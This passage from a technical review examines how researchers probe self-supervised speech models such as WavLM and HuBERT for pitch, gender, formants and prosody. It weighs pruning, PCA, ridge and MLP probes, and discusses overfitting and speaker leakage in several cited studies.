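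The researchers removed about 80 per cent of the self-supervised model's hidden units and trained the rest further. Phone recognition, speaker identification and F0 reconstruction all got worse, but less so when they kept the neurons for phones, gender and pitch than when they kept the units with the largest weights. In *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for speaker identity, with neurons they found without labels. When they cut MelHuBERT to an average of 867 hidden units per layer, speaker identification accuracy fell from 64.0 to 63.0 per cent if they kept these neurons, and to 54.1 per cent if they chose the units by weight.

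That is still more than a quarter of the hidden units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) also found large sets in a general audio model, averaging 165 neurons for each octave of synthesised musical notes in one dataset and 99 in another. These counts depend heavily on thresholds, since the researchers considered only the most selective 1 per cent of neurons. When they switched off 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech, the model became worse at recognising those two emotions. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

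None of these experiments tests whether the information is absent from the other units. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It trained sparse autoencoders on HuBERT and on Whisper, a speech recogniser trained with supervision. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, in this case of 6,144. For yes-or-no tasks such as telling male from female voices, the best 10 to 150 directions captured most of the relevant information, but erasing that information required removing about 2,000. A few units can therefore be enough to predict a feature even when hundreds of others carry the same information. The evidence supports the claim that some neurons specialise in gender or pitch, but not that these features are confined to those neurons.

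### A dominant dimension in WavLM

*Dimension 414 and Minimal Embedding Dimensions for Phonetic Feature Encoding in WavLM*, a 2025 report by Sivalingam and Thayasivam, makes a much stronger claim about a single dimension. They trained 39 MLP probes on WavLM Base, one for each combination of 13 layers and three phonetic features: voicing, frication (the hiss of sounds like "s") and nasality. They then estimated how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to each probe's output. Dimension 414 ranked first in 38 probes and second in the other.

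The ranking may owe a lot to the way they calculated it. They used Integrated Gradients, a method that moves from a baseline input to the real one in small steps and multiplies the total change in each dimension by its average effect on the output along the way. Their baseline was a vector of zeros. For a linear probe, the contribution of dimension i would simply be its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ. The researchers averaged the contributions over all samples and ranked the dimensions by the size of the result, which for a linear probe would be

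|wᵢ × average of xᵢ|

In a linear probe, a dimension that always equals 20 and has a weight of 0.1 would score 2, although a constant cannot help distinguish sounds. If a dimension were +1 for every voiced sound and −1 for every unvoiced one, with a weight of 1 and equal numbers of both, it would separate them perfectly but score 0. The actual probes were not linear, but the method probably still gives higher scores to dimensions with large average values.

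Dimension 414 could therefore be one of the outlier dimensions known from language models. Each transformer layer adds to the vector it receives, so an extreme value can stay in the same position from layer to layer, which would explain why the same dimension ranks first almost everywhere. Its contributions also fit this explanation, since they were positive for voicing and negative for frication and nasality. A nearly constant dimension works like an intercept, raising the prediction for common classes and lowering it for rare ones. Most speech sounds are voiced, while few are fricatives or nasals.

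This is only a guess, and there is some evidence against it. When Sivalingam and Thayasivam averaged the vectors over whole recordings, dimension 414 had absolute rank correlations of at least 0.7 with several measures of the vocal tract's resonances, so it must vary with the sound. But they tested it against 88 acoustic features in 13 layers and did not compare it with the other 767 dimensions, so it is unclear whether such correlations are unusual. They left checks with other baselines and random seeds for future work. Retraining the probes without dimension 414 would be a more direct test. If the probes' scores hardly fell, dimension 414 would not be dominant in any useful sense.

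### Axes chosen from the data

Researchers can avoid the model's own axes by letting the recordings determine new ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average vector from all the vectors and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A recording's value on component i is

cᵢ = vᵢᵀ(x − x̄)

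where vᵢ is the direction, with a length of 1, and x̄ is the average vector. For example, if two dimensions each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, the first component points along their sum and has a variance of 9. The second points along their difference and has a variance of 1. If someone rotated the whole space, the directions would rotate with it and each recording would keep its values, apart from a possible change of sign.

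These axes are also partly arbitrary. They depend on the recordings, so a corpus made with many different microphones may yield a component for microphones. When two components have nearly the same variance, a slightly different set of recordings can mix them. PCA also takes no account of pitch or any other feature, so a component need not match one, and a feature that causes little variance can be easy to decode yet spread over many components. Still, a match between a feature and a component is more informative than a match with a raw axis, because it means that the feature lies along one of the main ways in which recordings differ.

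Janse van Rensburg and colleagues applied PCA to pooled embeddings from layer 6 of WavLM-Large. They computed 50 components from LibriSpeech's 100-hour clean training set and compared each with twelve characteristics. Gender was the only categorical one. The others included average pitch, intensity (loudness in decibels), speaking rate and the first three formants, F1 to F3, which are resonances of the vocal tract. They also measured the zero-crossing rate, which is how often the waveform changes sign, and the harmonic-to-noise ratio (HNR), which compares the regular part of the voice with its noise. They hand-picked 750 training utterances from 50 speakers, as well as a development set and a test set that each had ten utterances from each of five men and five women.

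The table combines the best match for each characteristic on the development set with the results of a synthesis experiment in which the researchers changed one component at a time.

| Component | Characteristics it matched best | Effect of changing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Average pitch, gender, jitter, HNR | Pitch changes, then levels off; jitter and HNR do not change systematically |
| 2 | Intensity, speaking rate | Intensity changes steadily; no result for speaking rate |
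| 4 | F2 | F2 changes steadily |
| 11 | Spectral rolloff, zero-crossing rate | Both change steadily |
| 14 | Shimmer | No systematic change |
| 24 | F3 | F3 changes steadily |
| 26 | F1 | No systematic change |

Component 1 matches gender convincingly. On the 750 training utterances, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.96. With equal numbers of men and women, this means that a simple threshold on the component classifies about 98 per cent of the utterances correctly. The PCA did not use gender labels, and an unrelated component would have almost no chance of separating 50 speakers this well. Other matches are looser. Component 2 explained 40 per cent of the variance in intensity on the same utterances, and HNR was related about equally to components 1, 5 and 14.

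The development set is much weaker evidence about speakers in general. As with the repeated recordings of each child in the reading study, 100 utterances from 10 speakers provide little more than 10 observations of average pitch. A correlation of 0.80 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.86 with 100 independent observations, but 0.34 to 0.95 with 10. With only 10, the component might therefore explain anywhere from 12 to 90 per cent of the variance among speakers.

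It also matters how the researchers computed R². A component has no units, so they needed a regression line to convert its values into hertz or decibels, and they do not state which utterances they used to fit it. If they used the training utterances, the R² on the development set tests prediction on utterances not used for fitting, and an unrelated component would usually score around zero or below. If they fitted the lines to the development set itself, R² is just the squared correlation and cannot be negative. The highest of 50 such values would then be too high, for the same reason that choosing among 1,024 raw dimensions requires a separate test set. By Zhang's formula, the limit for chance correlations with 50 components is 0.28 (an R² of 0.08) for 100 independent utterances and 0.79 (an R² of 0.62) for 10.

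They describe R² as a score that can fall below zero, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they fitted the lines on other data. Even if they did, they picked the best component for each characteristic on the same 100 utterances they used to report its score, and gave no correlations for the test set. I would put little weight on the exact component numbers for the weaker matches, such as component 26 for F1.

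### Changing a voice one component at a time

The synthesis experiment offers separate evidence. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues added the same multiple of one component's direction to every frame of a test utterance:

modified frame = original frame + α × σᵢ × vᵢ

Here σᵢ is the component's standard deviation across utterances, and α sets the size of the change. The researchers varied α to move each component between −8 and 8 standard deviations from its average. They then generated new audio with a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM frames back into sound, and measured the audio's characteristics.

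Changing component 1 raised or lowered the average pitch, which levelled off when the changes became extreme. Utterances with a naturally high or low pitch followed the same trend. Average intensity stayed relatively stable, and the researchers report similar results for the other characteristics that had not correlated with component 1. As a control, on their demonstration page, they changed components 3, 5 and 7 by five standard deviations and heard no significant difference, so a large change does not by itself make the vocoder produce a new pitch.

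F1, jitter, shimmer and HNR did not respond systematically. A likely explanation for jitter is that component 1 matched it only because jitter differs between high and low voices. The vocoder may also be unable to reproduce such small irregularities, whatever the frames contain, and jitter is hard to measure in running speech. There is no result for speaking rate because the vocoder generates a fixed amount of sound per frame, so adding a vector to every frame cannot make an utterance shorter or longer. The link between component 2 and speaking rate therefore remains a correlation.

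These experiments show that a direction controls pitch in the vocoder's output. Whether WavLM itself uses that direction is a separate question.

### Separating the speaker from the speech

A pooled embedding mixes a speaker's usual voice with what happens in one utterance. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, separated the two before looking for meaningful dimensions. Their method approximates the frames of speaker k as a product of two matrices:

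X_k ≈ C S_k

The content matrix C is the same for all speakers and has 64 values per frame. The speaker matrix S_k converts them into that speaker's 1,024-dimensional WavLM vectors. Ideally, all speakers would say the same thing, so that only their voices differed. The researchers had no such recordings, so they took 8,192 frames from one speaker and matched each to the most similar frame from every other speaker. A singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, then gave the matrices with the smallest squared error and ordered the content dimensions by size. To get speaker dimensions, the researchers wrote each speaker matrix as a list of 65,536 numbers and ran PCA on the lists for all 1,596 speakers.

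Frame by frame, the second content dimension explained most of the variation in intensity, with an R² of 0.72. R² was only 0.14 to 0.29 for the formants. The twelfth content dimension matched pitch, with an R² of 0.375, and none matched gender. Among the speaker dimensions, the first matched pitch, gender and jitter, all with scores above 0.58, while intensity and the formants matched weakly or not at all. These speaker scores come from 331 people rather than ten, which narrows the confidence interval for an R² of 0.58 to roughly 0.51 to 0.65.

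The pitch score of 0.375 may be close to the highest a content dimension could reach. The researchers measured pitch in hertz across five men and five women, so much of its variance comes from differences between speakers, which the content matrix is supposed to exclude. If those differences made up 60 per cent of the variance, a content dimension could explain at most the other 40 per cent.

The synthesis results support this reading. Changing the twelfth content dimension moved average pitch between about 100 and 300 Hz without altering the apparent gender of the voice. Changing the first speaker dimension moved it between 100 and 250 Hz, and large shifts made the speaker sound like a different gender. Changing both at once widened the range to 70 to 340 Hz. For intensity, the content dimension had a much larger effect, moving it between 20 and 85 dB, compared with 50 to 65 dB for the speaker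 dimension. F1, which had not responded in the earlier study, now changed with its content dimension.

Extreme changes made the vocoder produce noise, so the measured pitch suddenly rose when the researchers lowered the twelfth content dimension by more than five standard deviations for a low-pitched speaker. Within the normal range, one kind of dimension set the speaker's usual pitch and the other raised and lowered the pitch during an utterance. Predicting the pitch of a particular frame requires combining both, which a probe limited to one dimension cannot do.

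## Linear probes and overfitting with few recordings

Unlike the correlation probe, a linear probe uses all the dimensions of a vector. Its prediction is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where x₁ to x_d are the values of the d dimensions, w₁ to w_d are their weights and b is a constant. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such a sum, finds the weights and the constant that minimise the squared errors on the training recordings. Vaidya and colleagues rejected this method for the children's pooled embeddings because they had about 1,013 training recordings and 1,024 dimensions. Their worry was justified for ordinary least squares. It is much weaker for ridge regression, a small variation that can cope with more dimensions than recordings.

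### A perfect fit to anything

Each training recording supplies one equation, in which the weighted sum of its dimensions plus b should equal its measured value. The reading study would have 1,013 equations and 1,025 unknowns (1,024 weights and b). A system with more unknowns than equations has infinitely many exact solutions unless some equations contradict each other. That can happen only if one recording's vector is an exact combination of the others, which practically never occurs with real speech.

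If we replaced every child's speech rate with a random number, least squares would still find weights that reproduce all 1,013 numbers. The training R² would be 1 for speech rate, pitch and the random numbers alike, so we couldn't use it to tell what the representation encodes.

Software usually returns the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all these solutions. Gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches the same solution, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019).

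### Why the error peaks when recordings and dimensions are equal in number

Suppose a feature equals a true weighted sum of the dimensions plus noise with variance σ². The noise includes measurement error and any part of the feature that no weighted sum can capture. Even the true weights would leave an average squared error of σ² on new recordings. Fitted weights add to this. When the dimensions are independent and normally distributed, and the number of recordings n exceeds d + 1, the average addition is

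excess test error = σ² × d / (n − d − 1)

With 1,024 dimensions, this comes to 13.7σ² for 1,100 recordings, 0.26σ² for 5,000 and 0.005σ² for 212,400.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit this result to a 1983 paper by Breiman and Freedman and extend it to cases with fewer recordings than dimensions. For the minimum-norm solution with n below d − 1, they proved that

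excess test error = (1 − n/d) × ‖w‖² + σ² × n / (d − n − 1)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. The part with ‖w‖² arises because n recordings can reveal the true weights in only n of the d directions. The part with σ² is the effect of noise, and for 1,013 recordings it is 1,013 / 10, or about 101σ². When the numbers of recordings and dimensions are equal or differ by one, the expected error is infinite.

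For example, suppose a feature has a variance of 1, with 0.8 from the true weighted sum and 0.2 from noise, so the best R² a probe can reach is 0.80. The last column of the table shows ridge regression with the best possible penalty, calculated with a large-sample formula from Hastie and colleagues.

| Recordings | Error added by noise | Expected R², least squares | Expected R², best ridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
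| 500 | 0.96σ² | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1,013 | 101σ² | −19.5 | 0.48 |
| 1,100 | 13.7σ² | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 1.05σ² | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 5,000 | 0.26σ² | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 212,400 | 0.005σ² | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Without a penalty, a researcher with 1,013 recordings could raise the expected score from −19.5 to 0.20 by discarding half of them. Nakkiran (2019) explains why in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. When n equals d, only one set of weights fits the training data perfectly, including its noise. These weights have to be very large because some recordings are nearly linear combinations of others.

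For example, a probe without b might be trained on two recordings with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The feature is unrelated to either dimension, so the true weights are zero, but noise makes the measured values 0 and 1. The only weights that fit these values exactly are −10 and 10, because a difference of 0.1 between the vectors has to account for a difference of 1 in the feature. With these weights, the probe predicts −20 for a new recording at (1, −1).

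A third dimension can make smaller weights possible. If the vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1.1, 1), the minimum-norm weights are −0.05, 0.05 and 0.995. They still fit the noise exactly, but for a new recording at (1, −1, 0) they predict only −0.1. Adding recordings also helps, because when they far outnumber the dimensions, no weights can fit all the noise, and most of it averages out. The reading study, with 1,013 recordings and 1,024 dimensions, is almost exactly at the worst point between these two situations.

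### How real speech vectors differ

The dimensions of a real speech model are far from independent, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not predict the error of any actual probe. However, Hastie and colleagues show that in large samples, correlation between dimensions does not change the error of least squares when recordings outnumber dimensions and no dimension is redundant.

When there are fewer recordings than dimensions, adding correlated dimensions can reduce a probe's error. Hastie and colleagues analysed a case in which every dimension is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables and the feature depends on those variables. Additional dimensions help to average out the measurement noise, so the error continues to fall as dimensions are added beyond the number of recordings. Speech vectors may resemble this case, since many dimensions probably vary with the same few properties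 of a voice. Even in this case, the error of an unpenalised fit rises sharply when the number of dimensions is close to the number of recordings.

According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), a minimum-norm fit to noisy data is harmless only if the effective rank of the dimensions, roughly the number of directions that share the variance, meets certain conditions. These conditions require many more weak directions than recordings, which a 1,024-dimensional vector cannot provide for 1,013 recordings.

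### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the squared errors. It finds the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where X has one row per recording and one column per dimension, y is the list of measured values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Subtracting the average from y and from each column removes the need for b.) The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. When there are fewer recordings than dimensions, XᵀX has no inverse, but adding λ along its diagonal gives it one. In the example with two recordings and two dimensions, a penalty of only 0.1 changes the weights from −10 and 10 to 0 and 0.48. The probe no longer fits the training values exactly, but its prediction at (1, −1) is −0.48 instead of −20.

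For independent, normally distributed dimensions, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, derived the best penalty:

λ = dσ² / ‖w‖²

For the feature in the table, the best penalty is 1,024 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 256, which gives an expected R² of 0.48 at 1,013 recordings. They proved that with the best penalty, more recordings never increase the expected error, so the peak disappears. The proof does not cover every kind of data, and they constructed an unusual distribution in which more data can increase the expected error even with the best penalty.

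Nobody knows σ² or the true weights in advance, so researchers set λ by cross-validation. They divide the training recordings into, say, five groups, fit the probe on four of them with a candidate value of λ, and measure its error on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been held out once, then average the five errors. After doing this for every candidate, they refit the probe on all the training recordings with the λ that had the lowest average error. Finally, they score it on the test recordings, which they did not use to choose λ.

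Some researchers leave out one recording at a time instead of a fifth of them. Hastie and colleagues proved that, for independent recordings and dimensions, this leads to the best penalty as the sample grows. It does not even require refitting, because the error on a left-out recording follows from the fit to all of them:

left-out error = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ)

Here Sᵢᵢ is the influence of recording i's measured value on its own prediction. If a probe misses a training value by 0.1 and Sᵢᵢ is 0.9, it would have missed by 1.0 if trained without that recording. When there are several recordings per speaker, researchers need to leave out all of a speaker's recordings together. Otherwise the speaker's other recordings make the left-out one too easy to predict, and the chosen penalty tends to be too small.

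Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues reduced WavLM's 1,024 dimensions to 50 principal components, though they then examined the components one at a time. With 50 inputs and 1,013 recordings, even unpenalised least squares has an excess error of only 0.05σ². But the reduction may discard directions that help predict the feature, and the part of the feature that depends on them then becomes additional noise. For the feature in the table, 50 components that kept 90 per cent of the predictable part would give an R² of 0.71, while 50 random dimensions would give about zero.

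### One penalty or one dimension

Vaidya and colleagues also objected that a trained probe needs a lot of tuning. Neural probes can have many settings, but ridge regression has only one, the penalty, and a typical search chooses from perhaps six values. The correlation probe also involves a choice, because it selects one of 1,024 dimensions. Ridge regression does fit 1,024 weights, but the penalty limits their size.

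Which probe scores higher depends on how the model spreads the feature across its dimensions. For the feature in the table, with 1,013 recordings, if the predictable part lies entirely in one dimension, the correlation probe finds that dimension and reaches a correlation of 0.89 (an R² of 0.80). Ridge regression reaches an R² of only 0.48, because it also has to estimate the other 1,023 weights. If the predictable part is spread evenly over all the dimensions, the correlation probe fails, while ridge regression still reaches 0.48.

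Ridge regression gives the same score in both cases because rotating the axes does not change ‖w‖². But researchers often standardise each dimension before fitting, which makes the penalty depend on the axes. A low ridge score can also result from having too few recordings, which researchers can check by fitting the probe to increasingly large portions of the training set. If the score is still rising when the full set is used, as it would be at 1,013 recordings in the table, the score understates what a linear probe could recover.

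### Counting independent examples

Probing frames instead of whole recordings does not solve the shortage, because the frames are not independent examples. Neighbouring frames cover overlapping stretches of sound, the transformer mixes information between them, and pitch changes little in 20 milliseconds. All the frames of a recording also share a speaker, microphone and room. At 50 frames per second, 71 minutes of speech contain 212,400 frames, and the formula gives a negligible excess error for that many examples, but it assumes that they are independent.

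Survey statisticians use a simple formula for data that come in clusters:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of frames, m is the number per recording and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same recording. The 212,400 frames might come from 170 recordings of 25 seconds, with 1,250 frames each. They would then be equivalent to about 1,690 independent frames if ρ is 0.1, or about 340 if it is 0.5. The formula is for estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide for probes. Still, 1,690 independent examples would mean an excess error of about 1.5σ², 300 times the figure for 212,400.

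Dependence between frames can also make the test unreliable. If a researcher assigns frames to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test frame will have a close neighbour in the training set, and the probe's score will be a poor measure of how well it works on new recordings. *BrainWavLM* (2025) avoided this by fitting ridge probes for acoustic features on 26 spoken stories (5.4 hours in total) and testing them on three others.

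Keeping each recording entirely within the training or test set is not enough if the same speakers appear in both. With 1,024 weights, a linear probe can easily tell a hundred speakers apart and predict each one's average pitch. If differences between speakers made up 60 per cent of the variance in F0, a probe that predicted only each speaker's average pitch would reach an R² of 0.6 on new recordings of the same people, but around zero or below on new speakers. A correlation probe is less prone to this error because it has no weights to adjust to individual speakers.

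Tanibata and colleagues reserved 6 of their 20 speakers to test their pitch probes. This was especially important for relative pitch, because the label depends on the speaker's median F0 and a probe could memorise the medians. For lexical stress (which syllable of a word carries the emphasis), they had only 600 segments from ten speakers, or 4.6 minutes of audio. They used five-fold cross-validation, with each speaker in exactly one test fold.

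The stress experiment also shows that a trained probe can perform well with fewer examples than dimensions. Each fold had about 480 training segments, and each pooled vector had 768 dimensions. A small neural probe reached an F1 of 0.865 for HuBERT and 0.88 for wav2vec 2.0 in the best layers. The researchers limited overfitting with a mild penalty on the weights and early stopping, which Hastie and colleagues describe as closely related to ridge regression.

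Familiar texts can inflate a score too, as with the paragraphs in the reading study. *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) warns that a classifier may rely on cues from the words or the speaker that do not carry over to unseen texts or speakers. Testing only on texts and speakers absent from the training data is harder, but a good score is then more convincing.

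### Predicting eGeMAPS features with ridge regression

Kakouros, Kocharov and Räsänen (2026) ran the experiment closest to the one Vaidya and colleagues decided against, in *Benchmarking Adult Addressee Classification Across Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Datasets*. They studied how adults speak to children and to other adults, and used ridge regression to predict the 88 eGeMAPS features from pooled WavLM embeddings. One of their datasets, ManyBabies, has 1,281 laboratory recordings of utterances from 15 mothers. In each of five splits, they set aside about a fifth of the data for testing, with no family in both the test set and the remaining data. That left about 1,025 utterances for training and development, roughly equal to the 1,024 dimensions of WavLM-Large's embeddings.

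The ridge probes did well on unseen families, even though ordinary least squares would perform worst with these numbers. With WavLM-Large, the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.84 for variation in the amplitude of the third formant, 0.80 for the average of one of the MFCCs and 0.73 for the 80th percentile of F0. Having too few recordings for least squares is therefore not enough reason to avoid linear probes.

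The other dataset, ACLEW, contains 9,909 English utterances from daylong recordings made with recorders worn by young children. It combines four corpora from different places, and the researchers trained on three and tested on the fourth. This test is stricter because the recording conditions change along with the speakers. WavLM-Large still reached correlations of 0.84 for the amplitudes of the first three formants, 0.76 for the harmonic-to-noise ratio and 0.705 for average F0. The smaller WavLM-Base+ reached 0.59 for average F0.

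Kakouros and colleagues also tried adding the standard deviation of each dimension over time, which doubles the WavLM-Large vector to 2,048 numbers, about twice the number of training utterances in ManyBabies. Some correlations fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.77 for the MFCC and from 0.705 to 0.69 for average F0 in ACLEW. The 80th percentile of F0 in ManyBabies became a little easier to predict with WavLM-Large and much easier with WavLM-Base+, where the correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.80. This is probably because a high percentile depends on how much pitch varies as well as on its average. They did not probe a third kind of pooling, which would have produced 294,528 numbers per utterance from WavLM-Base+.

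Each ManyBabies test set has only about three mothers, so these scores are less certain for new speakers than one might expect from 1,281 utterances. The tables cover only the ten features in each dataset that correlated most strongly with the output of a classifier for child-directed speech, and these features may not be typical of all 88. The tables also give correlations without R², which is at most 0.53 for a correlation of 0.73.

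The researchers also fitted separate ridge probes to the classifier's output, a single number per utterance. With WavLM-Large on ManyBabies, these probes predicted the 80th percentile of F0 with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.73 for probes on the embedding. They concluded that the embeddings preserve much more acoustic information than the final decision. Some drop was inevitable because one number cannot encode dozens of different features.

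Extra dimensions can still increase error when the dataset is larger. In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) predicted the eGeMAPS features of 34,054 clips of animal sounds and human speech from six pretrained audio models. R² was highest for loudness features, at 0.76, and lowest for F0 features, at 0.33. Joining all six embeddings into one vector of 6,400 dimensions usually improved predictions, but not always for the features that mattered most in a dataset, which the researchers suspected was due to overfitting. By the least-squares formula, going from 1,280 to 6,400 dimensions would raise the excess error from 0.05σ² to 0.31σ², though a well-chosen ridge penalty would reduce the difference. The researchers balanced their five folds by dataset but do not mention keeping each individual's clips in a single fold. The 414 dog clips, for example, come from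 only ten dogs, so the same dog may have been in both the training and test sets.

An earlier case shows how overfitting can affect a comparison between probes. Dixit, Catania and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition*, used ridge regression to predict eGeMAPS features from WavLM-Large embeddings of acted emotional speech. They wanted to find out which acoustic properties help a classifier to tell each emotion from neutral speech. For each emotion, they ranked the 1,024 dimensions by their importance to the classifier and kept the smallest set that performed best, which had between 20 and 130 dimensions. They then predicted every acoustic feature twice, from all the dimensions and from the top set, and calculated

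information increase = (RMSE_all / RMSE_top) × (1 / RMSE_top)

where RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. If the error is 0.8 with all dimensions and 0.6 with the top set, the increase is 2.2. It was generally highest for energy features, followed by frequency, spectral and temporal features. Dixit and colleagues hypothesised that WavLM's embeddings rely on energy to recognise emotions.

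A high value could also come from overfitting. The full vector contains everything in the top set, so with enough recordings and a suitable penalty, the full probe should never do worse. If RMSE_all is larger than RMSE_top, the most direct explanation is that the probe with 1,024 weights fitted more noise than the one with 20 or 130. The range of penalties may have made overfitting worse. Dixit and colleagues tried six values from 0.001 to 100, but for 1,024 independent dimensions with a variance of 1, the best penalty exceeds 100 unless the dimensions explain at least 91 per cent of the feature's variance, though correlated dimensions may need a smaller penalty.

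The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper gives neither the number of recordings nor the errors for individual features. Dixit and colleagues kept speakers separate when they tested the emotion classifier but do not say whether they did so for the ridge probes. Repeating the comparison with random sets of 20 to 130 dimensions would show how much of the increase comes from fitting fewer weights.

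## MLP probes, tuning and control tasks

A linear probe can miss a feature even with unlimited data if the feature depends on the representation in a nonlinear way. Suppose one dimension, x₁, tracks how far a recording's pitch lies above or below the average, and a researcher wants to predict the size of that difference in either direction, |x₁|. If positive and negative values are equally common and equally large, x₁ and |x₁| have a correlation of zero, so no weight on x₁ helps. An MLP probe avoids this problem by placing hidden units between the input and the prediction. With one hidden layer, it computes

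h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = w₂ᵀh + b₂

Each row of W₁ contains one hidden unit's weights, b₁ contains a constant for each unit, and the ReLU function, max(0, ·), replaces negative values with zero. Two hidden units are enough for the example. One computes max(0, x₁), the other computes max(0, −x₁), and their sum is |x₁|.

A typical small MLP probe has 768 inputs, 128 hidden units and one output (768-128-1). The hidden layer has 768 × 128 = 98,304 weights and 128 constants, and the output adds 128 weights and one constant, for a total of 98,561 parameters. A linear probe on the same vectors has 769. In the reading study, which used 1,024-dimensional vectors, an MLP probe with 128 hidden units would have had about 130 parameters per training recording.

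### Settings and how to choose them

Unlike ridge regression, an MLP probe has many settings. The number of hidden units limits which functions the probe can compute. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each step to discourage overfitting, and weight decay penalises large weights. The researcher also needs a rule for when to stop training. For their pitch, stress and phoneme probes, Tanibata and colleagues used 256 hidden units, dropout of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003 or 0.001, depending on the task. They held out a tenth of the training data and stopped training when performance on this held-out data had not improved for three or five passes through the remaining data.

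Trying several settings is reasonable, but reporting the best result inflates the score. Three widths, four learning rates and three dropout rates make 36 combinations, and applying each to 12 layers gives 432 probes. Suppose all of them have a true accuracy of 0.80 on a yes-or-no feature. On a test set of 200 recordings, the size of the one in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025), chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of

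√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.028

The best of 432 independent results would on average be about three standard deviations too high, at 0.88. But the probes share the same test recordings and tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the inflation. If their errors correlate at 0.75, the inflation falls by half and the best score is about 0.84. This can still make one layer look better than another when there is no difference.

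Researchers should make every choice on separate validation data and use the test data only for the chosen probe. This includes the choice of layer, which researchers often make by looking at the test scores. The validation set should contain speakers who appear in no other set, for the same reasons as the test set. Researchers should also tune each probe in a comparison equally thoroughly. Otherwise, an MLP probe with 36 settings to choose from may beat a linear probe with a single poor setting, even if the feature is perfectly linear.

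### An early study of 46 features

Shah, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *What all do audio transformer models hear?*, used MLP probes on an unusually wide range of features. They probed every layer of wav2vec 2.0 and of Mockingjay, which takes spectral features as input instead of a waveform. The 46 features included average pitch, jitter, words per second, the length of silences, the spacing of stressed syllables and the number of nouns. For each layer and feature, they trained a 768-128-1 probe on time-averaged vectors, with dropout and a learning rate of 0.0001, and reported its mean squared error.

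On LibriSpeech, the loss for average pitch in wav2vec 2.0 was lowest in the first layer, at 0.0018, and rose to 0.0042 by the eighth. The loss for words per second fell from 0.0130 in the first layer to 0.0050 in the eighth, then rose to 0.0116 in the last. In Mockingjay, most audio features were easiest to predict from the final layers. When each model's best layer was used, wav2vec 2.0 was on average 29 per cent better on audio features and 42 per cent better on fluency features, while Mockingjay was 16 per cent better on pronunciation features such as the share of speech that consists of vowels. There were large exceptions to these averages, such as average pitch, for which Mockingjay's best loss was 0.0009, half that of wav2vec 2.0.

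Comparing losses across the layers of one model is fair because the recordings, feature, probe and vector size stay the same. The losses can also show which of the two models predicts a given feature better. But Shah and colleagues mention no validation data, so the lowest of each model's 12 losses is probably a little too low.

A percentage difference in loss is a poor measure of how well a probe works. R² is 1 minus the loss divided by the feature's variance. If the variance is 0.02, halving the loss from 0.010 to 0.005 raises R² from 0.50 to 0.75. If the variance is 0.20, the same improvement raises it from 0.95 to only 0.975. The paper gives neither the variances nor R².

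Comparing losses between features is even less reliable. A loss of 0.0018 in squared hertz would mean a typical error of 0.04 Hz, which is implausibly small, so the researchers must have rescaled the features, though they do not explain how. The spectral centroid, the centre of gravity of a sound's spectrum, has the lowest loss of all the audio features in wav2vec 2.0, at 0.000335. But the loss is exactly the same in all 12 layers, and in 10 of Mockingjay's 12 layers. The most likely explanation is that these probes all predicted the average, in which case the loss equals the variance and R² is zero. Words per second has a loss 15 times as high in its best layer, but the probe clearly uses the representation there, since the loss is 61 per cent lower than in the first layer.

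The same problem affects comparisons between datasets. The researchers noted that losses for audio features were higher for spontaneous speech than for read speech, but spontaneous recordings may vary more, and the probes for spontaneous speech were trained on only 2,000 recordings. For non-native speech, the training and test recordings came from the same four speakers, so a probe could predict average pitch fairly well by identifying the speaker.

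Shah and colleagues also trained probes on random vectors as a baseline. A random vector contains no information about a recording, so the best possible prediction is the average and the expected loss is at least the variance. If the random-vector probe learns to predict the average, dividing the model's loss by the baseline loss gives 1 − R², so a ratio of 40 per cent corresponds to an R² of 0.60. If the probe overfits instead, which is quite possible with 98,561 parameters and 2,000 recordings, the baseline loss exceeds the variance and the ratio makes the model look better than it is. Beating random vectors is also a very weak test, because it shows that the representation contains some information about the feature but not that the model learned anything in pretraining.

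### Control tasks and selectivity

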